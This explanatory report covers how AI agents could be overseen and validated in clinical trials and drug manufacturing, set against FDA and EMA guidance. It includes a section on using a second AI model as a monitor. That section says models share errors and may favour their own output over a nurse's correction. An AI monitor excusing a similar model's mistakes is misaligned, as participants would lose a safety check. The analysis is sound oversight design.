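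Normally, staff copy data from the original records into a trial database, the sponsor combines and checks them, and FDA sees them much later. In *3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot* (Schell, 2026), Emma Meagher of the University of Pennsylvania, one of the pilot's sites, says that data can now leave the site as soon as staff enter them in the original records. This saves time but removes chances to catch mistakes. Sarah Moeller, an inspection consultant quoted in the same article, objects that data that arrive quickly are not necessarily sound, and that speed doesn't show whether properly trained staff obtained consent.

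In *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*, Tobolowsky and Valentine (2026) ask how FDA could warn a sponsor about a signal without revealing results the sponsor isn't supposed to see. They also worry that repeatedly looking at data as they arrive could lead to false conclusions. And it is unclear who has to act if FDA knows more than the sponsor.

Janet Woodcock, a former head of FDA, doubts that the extra layer will help much. She points out that investigators and independent committees already watch for harm, while a few hundred FDA reviewers would face thousands of trials (Potter, 2026, *FDA's Real-Time Clinical Trials Initiative Takes Shape*). In a blinded trial, reviewers would also struggle to interpret a single side effect. This is a strong objection to using the method everywhere, though Woodcock accepts that it may suit special cases.

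### The proposed early-phase pilot

The day after the announcement, the government published FDA's *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026). FDA proposed recruiting sponsors to test AI in early trials for tasks such as finding patients, choosing doses and monitoring safety. It asked how to measure the time taken to detect and respond to a safety signal, any change in the rate of side effects due to AI, and the agreement between AI-supported and traditional decisions. Agreement is a weak measure of safety because both decisions can be wrong, and when they differ, somebody still has to find out which was right.

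FDA's press release calls this a pilot of real-time trials, but the request is about AI in early-phase trials generally. A sponsor could use AI to choose doses without sending FDA any live data, or send live data without AI. (The Expedited IND pilot, which FDA (2026) proposed in June to speed up first trials in people, is a separate programme.)

It is no surprise, then, that commenters asked what the pilot was for. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports comments from PhRMA and BIO, which represent drug and biotechnology companies, and from Duke-Margolis, a health policy institute at Duke University. The points they raised included:

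- whether the pilot covers AI that acts autonomously or only AI that a person supervises
- how FDA would treat AI advice on dosing
- what consent forms should tell participants about AI
- whether the timetable was too short

Duke-Margolis also wanted a few consistent measures across the pilot, including the quality and timeliness of decisions and the validity of the AI system. It suggested that FDA share the lessons in public meetings.

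ACRO (2026), the trade association for companies that run trials for sponsors, gave more specific advice. It wants AI to support decisions, not replace them, and would require a human to be involved and rules to be set in advance whenever AI helps to raise a dose. It suggests starting with safety monitoring in cancer trials, then moving to riskier uses. It warns that testing only at well-funded hospitals could make AI seem to perform better than it would elsewhere. ACRO has a commercial interest, since it also asks FDA to let its members join the pilot directly, but its warning about well-funded hospitals also applies to the screening studies above.

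The Milken Institute's *Comment Letter* argues that technical teams shouldn't decide alone which safety signals trigger an alert. It proposes requiring each trial to document how patients help govern its AI. Patients may well weigh false alarms differently than engineers do. A patient with a fatal cancer might also accept a risk that one with back pain would refuse.

FDA planned to publish its selection criteria in July and choose participants in August. It then extended the comment period (FDA, 2026), which ran until 29 June according to Schell (2026). In early November, *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup* (Schell, 2026) still described the initiative as two proof-of-concept studies and a request for information.

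Its main champions, Commissioner Marty Makary and chief AI officer Jeremy Walsh, had left by then. Makary resigned in May. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official on AI policy, told PharmaVoice that it was unclear who now led the agency's AI work. Fakhouri saw no change in the FDA's policy on sponsors' use of AI and expected none.

The FDA's leadership then changed again when the administration named Sara Brenner acting commissioner on 30 November, two weeks after President Trump withdrew his nominee for permanent commissioner (Perrone, 2026, *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis*). The resignation of Kyle Diamantas, acting commissioner since May, took effect on 4 December, as Bascom and Cooper (2026) reported in advance in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*. Acting heads can typically serve 210 days, and ACRO recommended a pilot of 18 to 36 months, so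 the pilot would probably outlast the commissioner who starts it.

### When people approve wrong advice

Most of these proposals rely on a person approving what the AI suggests. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong, weakens that protection. *Automation bias: a systematic review* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled studies of computer advice in health care and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent.

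Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found a much larger effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. In the main test, 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right (%) | Correct when the suggestion was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
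| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the scans right when the advice was wrong. Training in AI may not solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 experiment, 44 doctors with such training worked through written cases with advice from a language model. Doctors given advice with deliberate errors scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others.

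These tests involved no real patients, so doctors might be more careful in a trial. They might also be less careful, because an agent may be right for weeks before it makes a serious mistake. Overreliance on AI has also been reported in industry. Dechert, a law firm, describes an FDA warning letter to a drug manufacturer whose representatives allegedly said they didn't know about a requirement because their AI tool hadn't flagged it.

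If an agent makes 400 eligibility decisions and 20 are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors misses four, while one who catches 20 per cent misses 16. The log shows 400 completed human reviews in both cases.

### Making review count

Reviewers have more time for each decision when fewer actions need their approval. A coordinator with eight hours to approve 400 actions has 72 seconds for each. If 340 of them are reminders in agreed wording, ordinary software can check those, leaving the coordinator eight minutes for each of the other 60. In a laboratory, people can approve a whole campaign of experiments in advance because software enforces the limits. In a trial, software limits can't establish that a participant's chest pain is harmless, so a doctor has to judge that case when it arises.

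The approval also has to come before the harm, so the woman's eligibility has to be confirmed before she takes her first tablet. An agent's decision to close a safety alert needs approval too, although a busy team might see it as just tidying up.

Reviewers need the source data as well as the agent's summary. An agent might report "kidney function normal" when the laboratory report shows that the test is three years old. It helps if reviewers read the report and make a judgement before seeing the agent's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that measures like this reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations of the advice did. People also liked the most effective measures least, so a sponsor that chooses review software by user satisfaction could pick a less effective one.

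A sponsor can test whether review works by planting errors. If it adds 20 invented patients with known eligibility problems to a reviewer's queue and the reviewer approves 16, the approvals offer little protection. The software must keep the invented patients out of the real trial data. The reviewer also needs the authority to switch the agent off and enough staff to continue the trial without it.

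### Committees that can stop a trial

An independent data monitoring committee usually consists of doctors and at least one statistician, none of whom has a stake in the result. It can see which treatment each group is receiving while the sponsor and the investigators remain blinded, so it can notice, for instance, that nearly all the liver injuries are in one group. The committee can normally only recommend stopping the trial, and the sponsor decides whether to do so. Participants are better protected if the committee's charter sets the stopping rules beforehand and requires a sponsor that rejects a recommendation to explain why to the ethics committee and the regulator.

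The committee depends on the data it receives. Suppose 12 of the 98 people on the pain medicine have liver injuries, compared with two of the 98 on placebo. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.01. If the agent misses half of the cases in each group, the committee sees six cases against one, and the p-value rises to about 0.12. An agent can therefore make a dangerous medicine look much safer even when it misses the same share of injuries in both groups.

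The committee should also receive figures on the agent's performance, such as how many side effects a person found in a random sample of conversations the agent had marked as uneventful. It could then recommend suspending the agent and having staff make the calls while the trial continues. If FDA is monitoring the trial in real time, the sponsor and FDA also need to agree in advance on what happens if FDA and the committee disagree. Tobolowsky and Valentine found no answer to this in FDA's plans.

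### Can a second model be the reviewer?

A second AI model could reread every conversation without fatigue, but as with the laboratory checks, it adds much less if it makes many of the same errors as the first. If each model misses 5 per cent of severe side effects, and the other also misses half of those, 2.5 per cent go undetected, ten times as many as if their errors were unrelated.

Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Using a reviewer model from another company is still sensible, but it doesn't guarantee an independent review.

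Models may also favour their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch AI didn't test safety monitoring, but a reviewer built on the same model as the agent might prefer the agent's note of "indigestion" to a nurse's correction to "chest pain".

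A second model can still be useful if it can raise alarms but not clear them. It might send the doctor conversations that the first agent marked as uneventful, with the relevant passage attached. Letting it clear alarms too would reduce the doctor's workload, but a mistake made by both models would then reach the participant without a person seeing it.

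## What do good clinical practice and drug regulators ask of those who use agents?

Sponsors have much less choice about following good clinical practice than about planting test errors or adding a second model as a reviewer. EU law requires them to follow its principles and to take account of the ICH guideline that sets them out. The FDA published the same guideline in September 2025. FDA guidance isn't binding by itself, but binding federal rules address many of the same subjects.

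### A guideline that never mentions AI

The guideline, E6(R3), is the latest revision of a standard that dates from 1996. Its purpose is to let regulators in different countries accept the same trial data. EMA's current text has three main parts:

- The 11 principles apply to all types of trial.
- Annex 1 turns the principles into duties for ethics committees, investigators and sponsors.
- Annex 2 adds advice for trials that collect data away from the hospital, build on patients' ordinary care or reuse existing health data.

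The principles and Annex 1 took effect in the EU on 23 July 2025, and Annex 2 takes effect on 15 January 2027. The imaginary pain trial would come under Annex 2 because participants report their pain through an app at home.

None of the guideline's three parts mentions artificial intelligence. They refer to "computerised systems", a term broad enough to cover a simple database or an agent. The omission fits the guideline's stated aim of keeping its principles relevant as technology changes. Sponsors may depart from the methods in the annexes if they can justify the alternative and it serves the same purpose.

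### Who answers for the agent's work

Sponsors and investigators stay responsible for the work they hand to others. A sponsor also keeps any task that its contract with a service provider doesn't mention.

The guideline defines a service provider as "a person or organisation", so an agent can't be one. The company that supplies the agent can. An agent also can't be one of the "qualified individuals" who run a trial, because the guideline measures qualification by education, training and experience. The most natural reading is that an agent is a computerised system, which qualified people use and which the responsible party must validate. (Validation means documented evidence that a system reliably does what people use it for.)

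Good clinical practice already assigns some tasks to people. A qualified doctor must be responsible for medical decisions about participants. The investigator or trained site staff must conduct the consent process, and the investigator must assess whether the medicine caused a serious side effect. An agent can prepare material for all three tasks, but a sponsor that let it take them over would have trouble defending that under the current text.

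Oversight is harder when several companies are involved in supplying an agent. For example, a sponsor might hire a contractor that rents an agent from a software company, and the agent might run on an AI developer's model. The sponsor must still oversee important work that its contractors pass on to others. It should have access to information about a service provider's performance, and its contracts should let regulators inspect the provider's records and facilities. Read literally, the definition of a service provider also covers the AI developer, because the trial uses its service.

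A sponsor may struggle to get inspection rights from a large AI developer with millions of other customers. The guideline helps somewhat by letting a provider rely on its existing quality procedures if they suit the trial, even if they weren't designed for good clinical practice. It doesn't settle whether a general-purpose AI developer's procedures would qualify.

When a sponsor proposes a provider for work that is the investigator's responsibility, the investigator makes the final decision on whether that provider is suitable. An investigator could therefore refuse a proposed service that uses an agent to phone the hospital's trial participants about side effects.

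The effort put into all these duties should match the danger to participants and the importance of the data, without burdening hospitals unnecessarily. An agent that formats meeting minutes needs far less oversight than one that looks for missed safety tests.

### An agent that checks 40 hospitals

Suppose the pain trial's 196 participants are spread over 40 hospitals and each makes six visits. Every night, an agent compares the new records with the protocol and lists possible deviations, meaning departures from the approved plan.

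The sponsor first has to decide which deviations count as important. Under the guideline, a deviation is important if it could significantly affect the reliability of the data or a participant's rights, safety or well-being. Giving the medicine to someone with kidney disease is clearly an important deviation, while a visit one day late usually isn't. The agent can apply these criteria, but the sponsor has to set them and take responsibility for them.

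A person then has to check the agent's list. The guideline describes central monitoring as the work of the sponsor's "qualified and trained persons", and allows data analysis to support them. The agent can therefore flag a missing blood test for a monitor, who decides what it means.

The people who monitor a trial at a hospital must not be involved in running it there. Sponsors would do well to apply the same rule to agents. In the earlier example, an agent switched participants from daily to weekly pain reports. If the same agent also checked for deviations, it might compare the reports with its own altered schedule and find nothing wrong.

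Once the monitor confirms a deviation, the hospital's investigator must document and review it. If it is important, the investigator must also explain it and, where possible, prevent a repeat. The monitor has good reason to filter the list first, because every false alarm that reaches a hospital wastes a doctor's time. Annex 2 similarly says that safety information from remote sources should reach investigators in a form that is "relevant, meaningful and manageable".

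Looking across all 40 hospitals can reveal problems that no single hospital would notice. If 15 of them miss the same blood test, the cause is more likely to be an impractical protocol or a supply problem than 15 careless teams. Where relevant, sponsors should set acceptable ranges in advance, such as no more than 5 per cent of safety tests missed, and look for a common cause when the trial falls outside them. If a failure could significantly affect participants or results, the sponsor has to find the root cause and correct it. The sponsor must also report serious cases to the regulator, the ethics committee or both, depending on local rules. The agent could be the root cause, for example if it was reading an old version of the protocol.

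These duties make it fairly clear who has to do what. They don't establish how good the agent has to be.

### Ten principles from EMA and FDA

In January 2026, the European and American regulators jointly issued ten principles for AI that generates or analyses evidence about medicines. The table paraphrases EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) and applies each principle to the agent at the 40 hospitals.

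| Principle | What it involves | For the deviation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centric by design | Ethical, human-centred values | A flag leads to a review, never to an automatic penalty |
| Risk-based approach | Validation and oversight that match the use and its risk | The sponsor tests hardest for missed safety checks |
| Adherence to standards | Legal, ethical, technical, security and regulatory standards | Good clinical practice and privacy law still apply |
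| Clear context of use | A defined role and scope | It finds possible deviations and doesn't rule on them |
| Multidisciplinary expertise | Experts in both the AI and its use, throughout | Monitors, doctors and engineers design and maintain it |
| Data governance and documentation | Traceable data, processing and decisions | Each flag links to a record and a protocol version |
| Model design and development | Sound engineering and suitable data | Tests cover every hospital's language and record system |
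| Risk-based performance assessment | Tests of the complete system, including how people use it | The sponsor also tests whether monitors reject false flags |
| Life cycle management | Scheduled monitoring and re-evaluation | The sponsor retests it after changes and at set times |
| Clear, essential information | Plain language about performance and limits | Hospitals learn what kinds of deviation it tends to miss |

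The principle on performance assessment goes furthest beyond E6(R3). Good clinical practice requires a validated system and qualified people, but it doesn't explicitly require a sponsor to test how well the people and the system work together. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions were all qualified, and testing the software alone would not have revealed that they would follow them.

The principles are not binding. The EMA and FDA present them as a foundation for developing good practice, and expect further work to inform policies and guidelines in each jurisdiction. Al-Faruque (2026), in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*, describes them as principles that sponsors "should consider". An inspector couldn't penalise a sponsor merely for ignoring one of them, but could object under good clinical practice if the agent wasn't fit for its purpose. Both sides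 could then use the principles' terms to argue the point.

Most of them are also only one or two sentences long, and none includes a number, a test method or an example. A sponsor could claim to follow all ten whether it had studied the agent carefully or only completed some paperwork.

### FDA's seven steps

A year earlier, FDA had proposed a much more detailed method in its draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The draft explains how to show that an AI model's output is credible, meaning that the evidence justifies trusting it for a particular use. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, the problems that prompted the guidance are biased data, opaque models, outputs that are hard to verify and performance that drifts over time.

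The draft covers AI that produces information for regulatory decisions about a medicine's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery and any use that only makes work more efficient, such as drafting a submission, as long as that use doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

If the agent at the 40 hospitals misses a deviation, a participant could remain in danger or unreliable data could enter the analysis. The agent therefore seems to fall within the draft's scope, although a sponsor might argue that looking for deviations is just efficient administration. An agent that books monitors' train tickets is outside the scope.

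Step 1 is to define the question of interest, which is the specific question or decision that the model helps with. "Is the trial going well?" is too vague to test. A better question is "Which visits involved an important deviation from the protocol?"

In step 2, the sponsor defines the context of use, which is the model's role and scope in answering that question, including what it reads, what it produces and what other evidence people will use. The framework focuses on a model's output, so for an agent the sponsor should also list its permitted actions. An agent that can close a query at a hospital has a different role from one that can only flag a visit, even if both run on the same model.

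Step 3 is to assess the model's risk, which combines model influence (how much the AI's output counts compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (how bad the result of a wrong decision would be). In FDA's example, a medicine has a life-threatening side effect, and a model alone decides which participants can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation for 24 hours. The model's risk is high because both factors are high.

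For the deviation agent, the consequence of missing someone's kidney disease is high however the sponsor uses the agent. Its influence is low if human monitors still check every hospital and treat its list as an extra, but high if they check only what it flags, because nobody else looks at the remaining visits. A sponsor that drifts from the first arrangement to the second to save money has raised the model's risk, even though the code is the same.

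In step 4, the sponsor writes a plan for establishing the model's credibility. The plan describes the model, the data used to develop it and the tests it must pass, with more rigour when the risk is higher. If the agent is built on a commercial language model, the sponsor usually can't describe the model's training data in any detail, but it can describe the agent's instructions and tools and build a good test.

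Suppose the sponsor wants 95 per cent confidence that the agent catches at least 95 per cent of important deviations. If the agent's true detection rate were only 95 per cent, the chance of catching all of 59 independent cases would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

So the test needs at least 59 known deviations, and the agent has to catch every one. The sponsor chooses 60 from earlier trials, after experienced monitors have agreed on each. The sponsor also includes many visits without deviations, because otherwise an agent that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

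Step 5 is to carry out the plan. If the agent catches 57 of the 60, its observed detection rate is exactly 95 per cent, but it still fails because the 95 per cent interval for its true detection rate runs from about 86 to 99 per cent.

In step 6, the sponsor writes a report on the results and any departures from the plan, and may submit it to FDA or keep it ready for an inspector. The report should mention that all three missed deviations came from hospitals that scan handwritten notes.

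Step 7 is to decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If it isn't, the draft gives the sponsor several options:

- reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence
- test it more rigorously or add development data
- add controls that reduce the risk
- change the modelling approach
- reject the model for this use or revise the context of use

Here the sponsor might sensibly have people check the hospitals with handwritten notes and use the agent only at the others. But because the sponsor chose this exclusion after seeing the results, the narrower use needs a new test with new cases. Dropping the difficult cases from the old test and declaring that the agent passed would repeat a trick described earlier for trial data.

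After the seventh step, the FDA's draft guidance also calls for regular performance checks and records of any change that could affect the output, according to *New FDA-Guidance for Industry draft on AI*, a summary for medicine manufacturers.

Suppose the revised agent passes and the trial begins. Of the 1,176 visits, 40 involve an important deviation. If the agent detects 95 per cent of them, it catches 38 and misses two. If it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other visits, monitors get about 57 false flags along with the 38 correct ones.

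Monitors check the agent by examining a random 200 of the 1,081 visits it didn't flag. About two times in three, they will find neither of the two deviations it missed, so a clean sample doesn't show that the agent caught everything. If an update cut the detection rate to 50 per cent, the agent would miss 20 deviations, and the same sample would find at least one of them about 98 per cent of the time. Routine sampling is therefore better at revealing that an agent has stopped working properly than at finding its last few mistakes.

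The draft encourages sponsors to talk to FDA early, and its framework could be most useful in those talks because it gives both sides a way to discuss whether 60 test cases are enough before the trial depends on the answer. Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, notes that FDA proposed the framework for its own use as well as industry's.

### Still a draft

FDA accepted comments on the draft until 7 April 2025 and appears not to have issued a final version as of early December 2026. Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, still called it a draft in February, and European regulators' notes from June also refer to FDA's "draft guidance". RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* reports that FDA's drug centre had added four topics to the guidance it planned to issue that year. One concerns AI, but it may not be the final version of this draft.

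Sponsors can follow the seven steps now, and doing so would help them answer an inspector's questions, but they do not have to. A final version of the guidance would not require the steps either, since FDA guidance normally describes the agency's current thinking and allows other approaches that meet the law.

Tala Fakhouri, the drug centre's contact named in the draft, is among the officials who have since left FDA. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency had itself announced plans to use AI agents in pre-approval reviews, inspections and administrative work. The number of AI uses that FDA reported rose by 148 per cent between 2024 and 2025.

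A search for "AI" may miss a final version, because FDA may no longer use that term. An executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in documents other than statutes (FDA, 2026). FDA's main page on the subject describes a regulatory framework for "SI" as a key priority (FDA, 2026). The new name doesn't change a sponsor's duties.

### Europe's timetable

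EMA is further behind on detailed guidance. At a meeting with industry on 2 June 2026, regulators said that guidance on AI in clinical development was still being scoped and drafted. They were preparing a concept paper for public consultation and aimed to complete the guidance in 2027, according to the meeting notes from EMA (2026). The pain trial lasts 12 weeks for each participant, so it could finish before the guidance is complete.

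Industry representatives raised four topics:

- how to sort AI uses by risk
- how much validation and documentation to expect
- how to oversee systems that change over time
- how to put the requirements into practice

The third matters most for agents, because a provider can replace the underlying model partway through a trial. FDA's draft is most useful for the second, and participants wanted the European guidance to fit with it. Otherwise, a trial with hospitals on both continents would have to justify the same agent in two ways. Participants also mentioned ICH M15, an international guideline on using models in drug development. RAPS reported that commenters on FDA's proposed pilot likewise suggested that the agency align its approach with other regulators.

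The participants also discussed whether the guidance should cover applications to start a trial as well as applications to sell a medicine. Covering only applications to sell would leave a serious gap. By the time a company files one, the agent has already screened, scheduled and monitored the people in the trial, so the advice comes too late to protect them.

The group invited companies to send technical comments or to bring them to a forum on AI and data, scheduled for 12 and 13 November. Its next meeting with industry was planned for 5 October. EMA and FDA planned to publish a shared glossary of AI terms in the last quarter of the year.

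Separate guidance will cover pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for side effects. EMA chose a question-and-answer format so that it can add answers as new cases come up, which suits agents better than a long guideline that regulators revise once a decade. It expects to consult on a draft in spring 2027.

### The AI Act and the Biotech Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research and testing on an AI system before it reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. If a university builds an agent only to run its own chemistry experiments, the agent is probably outside the Act.

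The exemption may not cover the deviation agent. Its users are doing research, but a company sells it as a product, and its underlying model has many other uses. Because of the word "solely", a sponsor would take a risk by assuming that the exemption covers every tool it uses in a trial.

Even if the Act applies, its heaviest duties are for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices that need an outside assessment, and AI for uses on a specific list. That list includes monitoring and evaluating workers, but not checking a trial for protocol deviations. If a hospital used the agent's flags to rate its nurses, the same software might become high-risk. Software that recommends doses for individual participants might count as a medical device.

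Most of the duties that matter for the trial come from good clinical practice. The AI Act would probably add few for the deviation agent as described here.

The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would affect trials more directly by amending the EU's clinical trials law to speed up the approval of trials that run in several countries. It also provides for guidance on AI in the development and use of medicines. At the June meeting, industry asked about the legal status of EMA's questions and answers under the Act, and regulators replied that they would contribute to the guidance the Act calls for. The Act would thus give EMA's work on AI a firmer legal basis, but guidance would still need to supply the detail. Faster approval would also leave regulators and ethics committees less time to examine how a sponsor plans to use an agent.

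### Do agents need rules of their own?

One position is that existing duties already cover agents. If a participant with kidney disease is wrongly given the trial medicine because an agent missed a test result, the sponsor and investigator have the same responsibilities as if an employee had missed it. Inspectors can ask why nobody checked the agent's work without a rule specific to AI. Good clinical practice also requires people to make medical decisions and handle consent, whatever tools they use.

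Supporters of this position can also argue that the technology changes faster than the guidance, since about eight years passed between the previous revision of E6 and the present one. A rule written for the chatbots of 2023 would fit today's agents badly, but a duty to use systems that are fit for purpose still applies. Special rules could also burden harmless tools merely because they contain a language model. The co-chairs of the June meeting seem open to this concern, since they asked industry to identify areas where guidance might not be needed.

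The opposing view is that the existing duties assume people do the work and software stores the results. Good clinical practice requires monitors to be qualified and databases to be validated. An agent that reads doctors' notes and judges whether something went wrong does part of a monitor's job, but it only has to meet the standard for databases. The guideline also doesn't explicitly require a sponsor to tell the ethics committee about an agent that works in the background, although the committee may ask for any information it needs.

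Another gap is that E6(R3) lets the people it regulates decide what counts as "appropriate oversight" of an agent, which could mean reading every flag, sampling the unflagged visits or glancing at a dashboard. An investigator who delegates a task to a nurse can watch the nurse work, ask questions and notice hesitation, but an agent may handle thousands of records overnight and give every answer with the same confidence.

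The first position is more convincing about responsibility, because a new law making sponsors answerable for their agents would add little, and a law that treated the agent as a responsible party could weaken participants' current protection. On evidence, the second position is stronger. Sponsors need to know what kind of test is good enough, when a change of model requires a new test, and which uses they must disclose to an ethics committee. Regulators could settle these points in guidance that they update often, without rewriting good clinical practice.

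E6(R3), the ten principles and FDA's draft do not specify what share of deviations an agent must catch, so the sponsor and the inspector have to settle it. Until they do, they can agree that the agent must be fit for purpose and still disagree about whether catching 57 of 60 is enough.

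## Can a language model be validated for regulated work?

Regulators have addressed AI in drug factories in more detail than AI in trials. Factories follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules meant to ensure that every batch of a medicine has the right identity, strength and purity. GMP covers how a company makes the tablets for the imaginary pain trial but not how it runs the trial, so a GMP rule on AI doesn't apply to an agent that screens patients. But software must be validated in both settings, and language models make that difficult for much the same reasons.

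### How a factory validates ordinary software

Suppose a machine weighs each pain tablet and rejects any lighter than 190 milligrams or heavier than 210. To validate its software, the factory writes down that requirement, tests weights on both sides of each limit, such as 189.9 and 190.1, and keeps the results. After that, anyone who changes the software must record the change and decide whether to repeat the tests.

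A few tests are enough because the program is short and always gives the same answer for the same weight. An engineer who has read the code and seen it accept 190.1 and 209.9 knows that it will accept 200. The test results also stay valid because the factory will still be running the same software next month. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, describes the validated state as a claim that the software in use is still the software that was tested.

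Now suppose the factory wants an agent to read each batch's production record and decide whether staff followed the procedure. The agent may flag a record on Monday and pass the same record on Tuesday. With the randomness in its output turned off, it might judge an identical record the same way every time, but still change its answer if an operator writes "ten minutes" instead of "10 min". An engineer can work out what the weighing software does between two tested weights, but nobody can work out from tested wordings how the agent will judge a record worded differently.

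Variation alone doesn't rule out validation. Drapeau points out that manufacturers already validate tests on living cells, which naturally vary, by measuring the variation and setting limits on it. Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* makes a similar comparison with visual inspection.

A good score might also reflect memory, if the developer trained the model on the factory's test records or close copies of them. Drapeau considers it impossible to rule this out, because the factory can't inspect the training data. That is too pessimistic for some uses. A batch record written after training ended can't have been in the training data, although a very similar older one might have been.

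The supplier may also replace the model after the factory has tested it. For a single task, an agent may look up the procedure, query a database, convert units and write a report, with each step depending on the ones before.

### Draft Annex 22

In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates, published a draft annex on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). According to the Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, EMA's inspectors drafted it with PIC/S. The new annex would supplement Annex 11, which covers computerised systems in general.

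The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers trained models in "critical" applications, defined as those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Other models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The draft also excludes generative AI and large language models by name, so the exclusion seems to cover even a language model with fixed settings and no randomness. For less critical work, a factory may use language models if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

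Drapeau notes that the draft never mentions agents. An agent built on a language model still falls under the exclusion, so the factory couldn't let one decide whether a batch is fit for release.

For the models it does accept, the draft sets out demands that would be hard to meet with a language model:

| Subject | What the draft asks for | Difficulty with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | A full description of the task and of common and rare inputs | Almost any text can be an input |
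| Pass mark | Performance at least as good as the process it replaces | Most companies have never measured their staff's error rate, according to Drapeau |
| Test data | Enough correctly labelled cases from every subgroup, kept away from the developers | The factory can't see what the developer trained on |
| Explanation | A record of which features of the input led to each decision | The model's own account may not match its computation |
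| Confidence | A logged score, with "undecided" considered when the score is very low | Fluent false statements can have high probability |
| Changes | An assessment of every change, and a justification for not retesting | The supplier may not announce a change |

Requiring an explanation makes sense for a camera that rejects cracked tablets, because software can produce a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced each decision. If the map highlights the conveyor belt instead of the tablet, a reviewer knows the model has learned the wrong thing. A reviewer can't use a language model's stated reason for passing a batch to check what influenced its decision in this way.

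Confidence scores pose a similar problem. In a well-calibrated classifier, about 90 per cent of decisions scored at 90 per cent are correct. But a language model's probabilities only describe how likely the wording is. "All temperatures were within limits" is a common sentence in batch records, so the model may give it a high probability even when one temperature was too high.

### How many test cases are enough?

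The draft asks for enough test data to give "adequate statistical confidence" but sets no number. Suppose the factory picks 300 batch records at random from the kind that the agent will handle, and the agent judges all of them correctly. As with the 59 test cases for the deviation agent, the factory can then say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, because at that rate the chance of 300 correct answers would be only

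0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

The agent's random variation doesn't invalidate the calculation, because testing each record once samples that variation along with the records. Testing 30 records ten times each would also produce 300 answers, but the evidence would be much weaker, because 30 independent cases support a limit of only about 10 per cent.

An error rate of 1 per cent may be too high. If trained staff misjudge one record in 500, the agent has to do at least as well, and showing that takes about 1,500 records without an error. The factory also needs enough records from each subgroup. To claim an error rate below 1 per cent at each of four sites, it needs 300 records without an error from every site.

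Even an agent that meets the limit can also easily fail such a test. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300 records without a mistake. The factory can decide in advance to allow one mistake, but then it needs 473 records to support the same claim.

For an agent that works in many steps, it matters what counts as a case. Suppose the agent takes 20 steps to judge a record, and the factory tests each step separately on 300 cases without finding an error. Each step could still go wrong almost 1 per cent of the time. If errors are independent, the chance that all 20 steps go right could be as low as

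0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Nearly one record in five could therefore contain an error. Keeping the error rate below one record in 100 would require each step to fail no more than about 0.05 per cent of the time, and showing this would take nearly 6,000 error-free cases per step. Testing the steps separately also doesn't show how mistakes spread, because each step receives a correct input in the test but may receive a wrong one in use.

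Testing complete runs is better. If the agent handles 300 whole records correctly, the 1 per cent limit applies to whole records, however many steps each one takes. But this testing can still miss mistakes on rare routes. An agent that chooses among three actions at each of 20 steps has about 3.5 billion possible routes, and a dangerous mistake may lie on one that it takes once in 10,000 records.

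The 300 results also apply only to the version that the factory tested. Suppose the supplier replaces the model and the error rate rises to 5 per cent. If the factory reruns only 30 records, it has about a one-in-five chance of finding no errors (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). Rerunning all 300 would almost certainly reveal the change, unless someone has since adjusted the agent's instructions to suit those records. The draft asks factories to record when and how many times they have used each set of test data.

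### Keeping control of changes

A factory can control changes fairly easily when the model runs on its own computers. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, Drapeau warns, the supplier may change the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters, and the factory can't assess changes it doesn't know about.

The factory can ask for a contract that requires the provider to fix the version, give notice of changes and keep the old version running while staff test the new one. It can also send the agent a few records with known answers every day to detect unannounced changes. The strongest protection is to download a model and run it locally, so that only the factory can change it. The factory is then responsible for the model's security and may have to use a less capable model.

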